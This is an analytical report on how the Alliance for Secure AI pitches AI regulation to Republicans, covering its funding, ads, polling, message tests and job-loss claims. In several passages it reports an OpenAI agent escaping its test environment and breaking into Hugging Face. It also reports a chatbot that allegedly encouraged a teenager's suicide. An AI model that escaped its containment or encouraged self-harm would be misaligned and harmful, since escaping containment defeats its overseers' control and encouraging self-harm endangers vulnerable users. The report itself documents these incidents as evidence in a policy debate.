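# How the Alliance for Secure AI presents AI risk to conservatives

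## The Alliance and the Republican audience it addresses

The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for binding rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign manager and former Tea Party organiser, founded it in 2025 and is its chief executive. The group went public that June with television ads, one version for Fox News and Newsmax and another for MSNBC and CNN, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). It calls itself bipartisan. Conservatives are probably the harder half of its audience to persuade, since a Republican president opposes most regulation of AI and many Republican voters distrust federal regulation. The group is unrelated to two similarly named bodies, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI.

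Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It doesn't require superintelligence and has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Preemption here means a federal act that overrides state laws on AI. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so preempting state laws without replacing them would leave few binding rules on AI.

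### What the Alliance is and what it asks for

The Alliance consists of a charity, which nonprofit registers list under the legal name Future Tech Insights Inc., and The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which lobbies Congress. In the second arm's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers 2025, Steinhauser listed the annual defence bill and six other bills. At least three of the six (the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the SAFE Chips Act) would tighten control over advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Another, the GUARD Act, deals with chatbots and minors, and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make employers report how AI affects their workforce. A Republican office could support most of these bills without holding any view about superintelligence.

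The same is true of the group's published agenda. In the Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities*, the group sets out four areas of work:

- Safety and evaluation: baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release.
- Accountability and liability: clearer product liability for foreseeable harms, guardrails for chatbots that deal with vulnerable users, and a bar on treating AI systems as legal persons.
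- Societal and environmental impact: openness about jobs lost to automation, help for workers, and attention to the energy that data centres use.
- National security and US leadership: limits on adversaries' access to the best American chips, and protection of supply chains against theft.

The word "superintelligence" does not appear there, and catastrophic risk comes up once, as something that testing should identify. Steinhauser's early pitch was similarly mild. International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional profile from the group's first months, describes the Alliance as "not calling for a halt to AI innovation" but asking for safety frameworks to go with it. By November 2026 the group was suing to freeze new models, so its public position, at least, has hardened considerably.

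### Steinhauser and the staff

Steinhauser is useful to the cause because of his conservative contacts. According to the Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff*, he was national director of federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a group that promoted limited government and trained many Tea Party activists, and he travelled to more than 40 states for it. He was the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington of 12 September 2009, which brought the Tea Party to the capital in large numbers. He ran Senator John Cornyn's re-election campaign in 2014 and worked on campaigns for Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, both Texas Republicans in the House. When he tells conservative legislators that AI companies need rules, he speaks as someone who spent years arguing that government should do less.

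Steinhauser's interest in AI also predates the Alliance. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that he and Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, had co-founded Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Beall told VentureBeat that, to their knowledge, it was the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. Steinhauser also sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank best known for its polls on AI.

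The Alliance's staff come from both left and right, but the balance differs by role. Both members of the policy staff came up through Democratic politics. Riki Parikh, the policy director, worked for Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet, and Caleb Knapp worked for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Both are registered lobbyists for the Alliance, as is Steinhauser. The senior people who shape the message come mostly from the right. Anang Mittal, who directs creative work, ran digital communications for the Speaker of the House and before that made videos for Mitch McConnell. Peyton Hornberger, the communications director, and Dylan Oliver, who manages social media, both came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organisation. Hornberger's press office also includes a former Democratic National Committee staffer. Hiring from both sides is sensible for a group that makes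 separate ads for separate audiences, but a suspicious conservative could point out that Democrats do most of the policy work while Republicans do much of the talking.

### Who pays

The Alliance's donors are not public, and American law does not require a charity of this kind to name them. Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists a San Francisco address for the charity, a tax exemption dating from 2025, and assets, income and revenue of about $100,000 each. Those amounts can't describe the group today, because its first ad campaign alone cost six figures and its staff page lists ten people. The three identical round numbers look more like an estimate made when the charity applied for its exemption than a year's accounts.

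Opponents on the right say that groups like the Alliance are funded by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money, and some of its richest donors fund work on AI risk. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, says public distrust of AI was manufactured through a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

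*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, has since put larger numbers on the charge. It counts $5.9 billion already spent by donors tied to effective altruism or to the AI company Anthropic, and another $37.8 billion pledged. It puts these donors' political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Republican lawmakers are most likely to remember that last figure. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a narrower accusation about a different organisation, Humans First. It alleges that employees of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, set up Humans First and recruited an associate of Steve Bannon to make it look as if it had started on the right.

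In broad outline, The Dossier's argument would fit the Alliance rather well, since it is a safety group fronted by a conservative. But neither The Dossier nor the Bull Moose Project's summary of its findings mentions the Alliance or offers evidence that this money reaches Steinhauser. For now, the charge is guilt by association, though the Alliance could refute it by publishing its donors and has not done so.

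Steinhauser has answered a related accusation. After OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it (the Alliance was not one of them), he told TechCrunch (*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, 2025) that the company seemed convinced its critics belonged to a conspiracy. His reply addresses the critics' motives but not their funding. Others have directed the funding argument back at those who make it. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former chief of staff to Trump oversees. Critics quoted in Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) call the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, on which there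 is some polling.

### The split among Republicans

Trump leads the side that wants few rules. In September 2026 the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his reply: "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He added that only China was happy about it and that whoever wins AI wins.

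Sacks made a more careful argument the same week. He wrote that if the companies find their own unreleased models frightening, they are free to slow down without anyone's permission. Demanding their preferred rules first would show that they were after regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument, saying that people who are building Frankenstein should stop rather than ask the government for regulation. This is a decent argument against the companies. It works less well against a group like the Alliance, which sells no AI, and it doesn't address the reason a company might want a law, which is that a firm that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't.

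Technology investors have funded the same side. The super PAC Leading the Future started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was struggling. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC took in no new donations in the previous quarter. The White House had also shifted its position slightly by then. Its new Super Intelligence Force first met that month and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models.

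Populists and social conservatives, many of them otherwise loyal to Trump, are on the other side. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* show, is the best known of them in MAGA, the populist movement that formed around Trump. He has urged the party to make AI a higher priority. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored bills on chatbots and on AI layoffs. Governor Ron DeSantis has led Florida Republicans in proposing state AI rules, which the Alliance praised. Even The Dossier, which alleges astroturfing, grants that the scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may well be genuine, and that they came to it "through a distinctly conservative and biblical lens". If so, the Alliance did not have to invent a conservative case against the AI companies, because one already existed.

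These Republicans are no longer quite alone in Congress. Public First Action, a separate safety group, has announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The campaign starts with Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Smalley reports that 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety in November 2026. Seven were Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of its three chairs. They are a tiny share of House Republicans, but they joined while the White House still opposed regulation.

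### What Republican voters think

Republican voters are much more worried about AI than Trump is. Hashim and colleagues cite a Politico poll, published on 16 September 2026, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among Trump's 2024 voters, 17% called this almost certain, the same share as among Harris voters. Some of that 17% were presumably expressing alarm rather than making a forecast.

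A partisan gap appears on milder questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for *The Economist* on 18–21 September in which 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. The two results are compatible, because Republicans may have about as many extremely alarmed people as Democrats do, but far fewer who consider the risks serious without being extremely alarmed.

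The most useful figures on Republicans come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September. Its margin of error is four points for the whole sample and wider for each party. When asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. This is weak evidence, because respondents could choose safety without giving anything up. It is harder to dismiss the gap between the 77% of Republicans who approved of Trump's performance as president and the 40% who approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% were not sure about his AI policy and 18% disapproved, so the gap came more from uncertainty than from opposition. The undecided Republicans are a natural target for a persuasion campaign.

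In a national AP-NORC poll of 8 October, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even if everyone who withheld support for the standards was a Republican, about half of Republicans would still be in favour. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. If that holds among Republicans, scams and foreign adversaries are easier subjects for the Alliance than loss of control over AI.

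All these surveys date from the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the companies' own chiefs were in the news asking for a slowdown, so they may have caught opinion near a peak. They also measure worry rather than how people will vote. Hashim and colleagues, who think Trump's position is bad politics, concede that AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters called most important, roughly level with crime. The issue had not obviously hurt Republicans either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

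Candidates in close races started to hedge on AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine spoke of balancing its promise against its risks. In Colorado, a Trump-funded political committee attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Most Republican voters probably agree with a Republican who breaks with the president on AI, but few are likely to reward that politician for it because AI ranks so low among their priorities.

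## The 2025 launch: Big Tech, surveillance, China and extinction

Since AI ranks so low among Republican priorities, the Alliance's launch material mostly tied it to issues conservatives already cared about. On 21 June 2025, nine days before the first ads, Steinhauser published an op-ed titled *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* on the conservative opinion site Townhall. He told conservatives that they had a duty to act while they held power and listed public figures on the right who had already joined the cause, including Hawley, DeSantis, Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He also granted that AI could bring growth and jobs, since the largest technology companies would invest at least $300 billion in it that year.

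### The op-ed, argument by argument

In each argument, Steinhauser starts with a belief many conservatives hold and connects it to a risk from AI. One argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

| What Steinhauser invoked | The conservative belief behind it | The AI risk he drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley's "left-wing leanings" | Big Tech is a political opponent | A few companies in San Francisco gain too much wealth and power |
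| Censorship during the pandemic and collusion with the Biden administration | The platforms silenced conservatives | The same companies build advanced AI without safeguards |
| The "deep state" | Unelected officials turn their power on dissenters | Companies and government use AGI to run a police state |
| The National Security Agency's 2013 spying scandal | Agencies will spy on Americans if they can | AI makes mass surveillance far more thorough |
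| Reagan and "peace through strength" | America is safe when it is stronger than its enemies | China, rogue regimes and terrorists turn AI on the United States |
| Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Defence is the government's first job | A new pathogen kills hundreds of millions, or attackers take over power and water systems |

Distrust of Silicon Valley is the easiest argument to explain to conservative readers, but it is probably the weakest reason for safety rules. Steinhauser cited a Silicon Valley Bank figure that about 40% of the money US startups raised in the previous year came from funds focused on AI. That is a sign of concentrated investment, but it has no bearing on whether the companies' politics make their models more dangerous. A hazardous model would be just as hazardous if it came from a right-wing company. The industry's politics were also mixed by then, since some of its richest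 investors wanted the same light regulation as Trump.

In his censorship argument, Steinhauser named Google, Meta and OpenAI together, but OpenAI ran no social network or search engine during the pandemic and released ChatGPT only in late 2022. The argument applies to OpenAI only by analogy. A company that decides what a chatbot will answer has some of the power of a company that decides which posts to remove. That worry is reasonable, and it grows as more people get their information from chatbots. But the obvious remedy, a rule about political neutrality, wouldn't address bioweapons.

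Steinhauser could have made a stronger argument about surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The agency still needed analysts to interpret the data, which limited how many people it could watch closely. AI that reads and summarises records cheaply removes much of that limit. Steinhauser mentioned AI's growing "intelligence-gathering capabilities" but didn't explain this. He also didn't address the concern that a reader who fears the deep state may not want a federal agency inspecting AI companies. He asked what role federal or state policy should have but never answered, calling only for "proper safeguards" and "meaningful action".

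The national security arguments suit a conservative audience best. Even conservatives who want a small government generally expect it to defend the country from foreign attack, and checking before release whether a model can help someone make bioweapons directly addresses the danger Steinhauser described. However, he gave no source for the figure of hundreds of millions of deaths, which is better read as a worst case than as an estimate.

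In every row of the table, AI helps people do harm more effectively. Steinhauser wrote of AI's "very real threat to humanity" and asked why Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was betting on superintelligence, but he did not argue that an AI system might escape human control. Job losses, which he mentioned only briefly, are the only risk in the op-ed that doesn't depend on someone misusing AI or using it to gain power.

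This omission matters because misuse and loss of control call for different responses. If the danger is that the wrong people will have powerful AI, a conservative could sensibly conclude that America should build it first and keep it from China. The phrase "peace through strength" encourages that conclusion, which is close to Trump's position. But building it first would not protect America if nobody can reliably control such a system.

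Advocates could make the loss-of-control argument to conservatives. A conservative psychology professor did so in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, and posted the text online (Geoffrey Miller, 2025, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*). He said that superintelligent systems that people can't understand, predict or control might exterminate humanity. His reason was that engineers train today's models, which are networks with over a trillion connection weights, instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software, and that nobody knows how the trained models work.

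But Miller, who puts the chance of extinction at well over 50%, then remarked that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about it. He spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived. If even he moved on quickly, Steinhauser's decision to leave extinction out looks like ordinary caution.

### The two television ads

Nine days later, the ad for conservatives brought up extinction again. According to The Hill, the ad was for Fox News and Newsmax and opened with a clip from Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asked Elon Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent". The ad then cut to Bannon, who said that what tech companies call productivity gains mean "human beings who are now tech workers eliminated".

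The spot for MSNBC and CNN was entirely about work. Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, called AI the most disruptive thing ever to hit labour markets, and Senator Bernie Sanders warned viewers that their jobs would not exist in 10 or 15 years. Sanders's message was close to Bannon's. The main difference between the ads is that only conservatives heard about human extinction, even though critics on the right often describe that fear as coming from the left.

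Cruz was a clever choice because he was then leading the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, which the Alliance opposed, and the ad used his own podcast against him. The Alliance bought ad time in the Washington area while Congress was arguing over that proposal as part of Trump's budget bill, so it probably most wanted to reach lawmakers and their staff.

Musk's 20% is a personal guess. When a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, anyone can look up how often it rained on past days with the same forecast. Nobody can check Musk's number that way, because there are no past encounters with superintelligence to count. In the clip, Musk also gave no time period and didn't explain how the killing would happen. His guess is still evidence that a man who runs an AI company is worried, and even a much smaller probability would justify a lot of precaution. But a viewer could easily mistake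 it for a measurement. The phrase "killer robots" is also misleading, since the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face a year later did so without a body.

### Surveillance and China after the launch

The Alliance kept up the surveillance argument and gave it more specific targets. In July 2025 its communications director, Peyton Hornberger, criticised Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts, in a USA Today op-ed, *We’re creating AI that could surveil US citizens* (Hornberger, 2025). She began with faith, freedom and independence from the British crown, then warned that foreign governments like China, and potentially Americans' own, threatened liberty. The Steamboat Institute, a conservative organisation that counts her among its "Emerging Leaders", reposted the op-ed that September.

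Steinhauser went further in February 2026, in RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans*. He wrote that Immigration and Customs Enforcement's 2025 budget had tripled to nearly $30 billion and that much of the money was going to surveillance technology. He objected to Palantir's work at the health department and the tax agency. He also described the licence plate cameras that the private company Flock supplies to thousands of police departments, and a network through which Massachusetts shares drivers' locations with more than 7,000 agencies and organisations. The Townhall piece had presented the Biden administration and the deep state as the abusers. In this article, awkwardly for a Republican strategist, they included an agency at the centre of Trump's immigration policy.

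Some of the evidence in RealClearWire is weak. Steinhauser counted more than 1,700 uses of AI that federal agencies had reported, but that total covers every kind of use and is a poor measure of spying. He also said that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wanted more surveillance now for more freedom later, but the words he quoted from Karp describe a system meant to "limit, not expand" what officials can see. A reader may well doubt Karp's promise, but it isn't the position Steinhauser attributed to him. Licence-plate cameras do not depend on frontier models (the most capable at a given time), so the case for restricting them is largely separate from the case for restricting frontier models.

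The Alliance moved from rhetoric about China to lobbying for the chip bills. It still supported export controls in November 2026, when Trump intervened to return Jensen Huang to the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) reported that the intervention intensified Washington's argument about selling such chips to China. Analysts cited in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected it to divide Congress from the White House and build bipartisan support for curbs.

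Conservatives can easily support export controls as national security, but these controls do nothing to stop an American model from escaping its developer's control. The fear of China that makes them popular is also the most common reason for not regulating American companies. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead to China, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. Steinhauser's answer is an agreement with China, and tests with conservative men suggest it may be easier to persuade conservatives to support one than it sounds.

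### Whether the tailoring is opportunistic

The Alliance runs one ad on Fox News and another on MSNBC, and its writing is similarly divided. Steinhauser has published in Townhall, while the Alliance's press secretary, Stephanie Justice, writes for Common Dreams, a progressive site. A critic could say that the Alliance wants rules on AI for its own reasons and gives each side whatever argument will persuade it.

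The natural reply is that AI carries many risks, a short ad has room for one or two, and each audience hears a true part of the same argument. This seems right for the ads, since AI could both eliminate jobs and kill people, and neither ad contradicts the other. The Alliance also released them on the same day, so anyone could compare them. Steinhauser's 2026 op-ed on surveillance addressed both parties in one text, with a line for progressives who want to hold immigration agents accountable and another for conservatives who fear big government.

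The reply works less well for the Townhall op-ed. Justice probably wouldn't tell readers of Common Dreams that Silicon Valley is too left-wing. More importantly, each argument should support the same conclusion as the whole case. The bioweapon argument does, because it supports testing models before release, which the Alliance wants. The censorship and surveillance arguments mostly don't, and neither subject is among the four areas of work in the Alliance's published agenda. A conservative persuaded by them would have good reason to distrust AI companies but no particular reason to support the Alliance's bills.

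A coalition built this way can also split once its members have to write a law. Spitfire News raised this problem about Humans First, the group that The Dossier accused of astroturfing. A Humans First organiser had praised an AI policy framework from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn also co-sponsored an online safety bill for children, and according to Spitfire News she heavily insinuated that its real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read. Progressives who joined to restrain technology companies might find that they had helped to pass a law with a very different aim.

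Tailoring the message to conservatives can also alienate allies. Miller's talk listed Rationalists, a community that includes many AI safety researchers, among the people who he said had replaced religion with faith in superintelligence. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Miller's post, had expected to welcome an appeal to conservative values but thought much of the talk demonised people who build AI and people who work on its safety. Sotala feared that listeners would discount the experts who knew most about the problem. Miller replied that stigma was the main tool available. Steinhauser's attack on "Big Tech" is milder and spares the researchers, but it also relies on a villain from the other political side. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. The Alliance benefits more than most groups from this low polarisation,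 which partisan villains put at risk.

### Which messages move Republicans

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented test of AI messages. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, and its score rose when people picked it as most compelling and fell when they picked it as least. The researchers weighted the answers by age, region, 2024 presidential vote and other traits.

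Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well and varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did only modestly overall and resonated mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This result bears most on Republicans, and it favours the bioweapon passage in the Townhall op-ed and counts against opening a conservative ad with the annihilation of humanity.

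Forced choices rank messages against each other but can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The lowest-ranked message might persuade a few people who care enormously, even if the top one persuades nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected the issue to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

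Surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favours marriage and traditional families, offer some support for the populist frame. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement ended with the claim that AI "works to undermine America". Only 32% of voters agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found Trump voters in those states more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. However, respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a strongly worded statement, and Andreessen's statement is an unusually extreme version of optimism.

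The evidence most relevant to the Alliance's problem comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each passage. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script in the first round cited warnings from Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The Alliance's conservative ad had relied on a similar warning from Musk, while its liberal ad had not used him. The focus groups suggest that the Alliance used Musk's warning for the less receptive audience.

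For the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but doesn't give a number or the size of the groups. The researchers also made other changes to the script between rounds, such as openly admitting that the risk sounds like Hollywood, so the break-in story may not explain the whole effect. Measuring its effect properly would require showing the story to a random half of a large sample of Republicans and comparing the two halves' support for a specific rule.

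The finding is still plausible, and the 2025 result on existential risk may be out of date, since Trippenbach and colleagues had no such incident to describe. Conservatives in the groups also worried more than liberals about China getting American chips. Some of the men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which suggests that Steinhauser's vague call for safeguards was a mistake. Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, participants backed six such measures, including government testing, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and stronger chip controls. In the script that worked best, with men and women on both sides, the break-in came only after problems people already recognised, starting with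 jobs, data centres and harm to children.

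## Jobs, children and the right of states to regulate AI

Jobs and harm to children were among the Alliance's main subjects well before those focus groups met. The Alliance connects both to the principle that states should govern themselves, which many conservatives held long before AI. It argues, roughly, that AI is costing people work and hurting children, that Congress has done little about either, and that the federal government should therefore not stop the states that are passing their own rules. The claim about jobs is the most disputed part of this argument.

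### How JobLoss.ai counts layoffs

In March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that tracks layoffs linked to AI. Michalewski (2026), in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, explains the method. The site covers mass layoffs since 1 January 2025 in which AI was a material factor, and it relies on reports from AP, Reuters, CNBC and other large outlets. Each entry gets one of three labels:

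- Explicit: the company itself cited AI or automation in an official statement.
- Blamed: credible news outlets named AI as the main cause.
- Mixed: AI was one of several reasons for the cuts.

By June 2026 the total was 126,510 jobs. It appears to combine all three labels, so a job lost partly to AI counts as much as one lost entirely to it.

Steinhauser used the tracker in an April op-ed for The Washington Times (2026) to argue that an "AI-caused jobs crisis" was already under way. He wrote that the total had passed 90,000 worldwide, compared with about 2,000 a year earlier, an increase of 4,400%. This comparison is misleading because the count started from zero in January 2025, so the earlier figure covered about three months and the later one about 15. Steinhauser also wrote that the trendline "is moving in only one direction", but a running total never falls, and this one would have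 grown even if AI layoffs had been slowing down.

He also warned that AI could destroy 300 million jobs worldwide. That number matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of full-time jobs exposed to automation. Many people in those jobs may keep them but work differently.

Better evidence of a rise comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced US job cuts by the reason employers give. It attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to EconoFact (2025), and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026, according to Allwork.Space (2026). That is nearly five times as many per month. In March 2026 employers cited AI for a quarter of all cuts, more than any other reason, though it ranked fifth over the first three months of the year. Steinhauser was therefore right that companies blame AI for far more layoffs than they used to, but it is harder to establish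 whether they are right to blame it.

### What the Block layoffs prove

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it was cutting 4,000 employees, about 40% of its workforce. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) quotes Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who wrote that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams, are enabling a new way of working". Under the tracker's definitions, this is an Explicit case, the strongest kind.

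Dorsey's statement is good evidence that the cuts were real and that he wanted people to associate them with AI. There is also some reason to believe that AI caused them, since Block's gross profit had just risen 24% from a year earlier (Fortune, 2026) and he had no collapse in business to explain away. But Block had also tripled its headcount in earlier years (Tech Brew, 2026). Constantz and Mason (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing*, pointed to that overexpansion and to a falling share price. "AI-washing" means blaming AI for cuts a company wanted to make anyway. An executive who has hired too many people would presumably rather talk to investors about new technology than about the hiring.

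AI is responsible only for those of the 4,000 job losses that would not have happened if the AI tools had not existed. If Block would have cut 2,500 people anyway, AI would be responsible for 1,500 losses, but the tracker's method would count all 4,000. Nobody outside Block knows the real split. It would help to know whether the remaining staff now do the same work with AI, and whether Block later rehires for the same roles.

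The tracker's count could also be too low. Stephen Innes, an analyst quoted by Fortune, said that some large employers had played down AI's part in their cuts. Steinhauser agrees, and in his op-ed he treats corporate phrases like "becoming more efficient" as excuses. That is probably true of some companies, but it is unreasonable for him to trust companies' explanations only when they blame AI.

Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI rather than to replace them with it. Roger Lee, who runs a separate list of technology layoffs, expressly includes cuts made "to fund AI investment" in his *AI Layoffs Tracker*. Steinhauser's leading example may belong in that category. He wrote that Meta had hinted at firing 15,000 people while it increased its spending on AI. Meta has since cut 8,000, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). People lose their jobs either way, but cuts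 made to fund AI are weaker evidence that AI can do their work.

Even if AI caused every loss on the list, the total would be small compared with ordinary turnover in the labour market. EconoFact notes that 5.1 million Americans left or lost a job in August 2025 alone. The tracker's total through June 2026 is about 2.5% of that number.

### Whether the losses appear in employment data

Economists can look for a jobs crisis without relying on what companies say. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the occupations people select when they claim unemployment benefits. It groups these occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. If AI were causing mass layoffs, claims from the occupations where a model could do the most work should have risen relative to claims from other occupations.

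By May 2026, researchers had found no statistically significant increase across California in the share of unemployment claims from the occupations most exposed to AI. That share was 30.3% in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019. The September update to their *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) didn't change this finding much. The three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell about 4%, to 49,900.

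Some groups did worse. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. AI probably wasn't the main cause of the 2023 peak, because it came only eight months after ChatGPT's release and while technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. Neither reason applies as well to the high level of claims three years later.

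Hyman and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect layoffs like Block's. They looked at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs and found that claims from former staff jumped in the week of the cuts. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. This suggests that a large enough wave of similar layoffs would be visible in the state's data, though it doesn't prove that AI caused these six.

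The most worrying evidence is about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers and also found no widespread job loss. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in their sample grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

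Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably explains some of the gap, though the share could be anywhere from modest to large.

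The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than laying them off. JobLoss.ai can't count jobs that employers never advertised, and unemployment claims miss most of this too, because people who have barely worked usually don't qualify for benefits. The Alliance has put its effort into counting layoffs, while the best evidence of harm concerns first jobs. A warning to parents that their children may struggle to start a career would be better supported than talk of a general jobs crisis, and would probably suit a conservative audience at least as well. The Alliance has backed a bill that would make employers report AI's effects on their workforce, which would be most useful if it covered unfilled positions as well as layoffs.

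### Chatbots and children

Harm to children is easier to connect to a particular company and rule. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified before Congress about their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged Adam. The couple are suing OpenAI for wrongful death. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Hornberger called this the first such case against the company and said of the public reaction, "a lot of people are waking up to this, and they're not happy".

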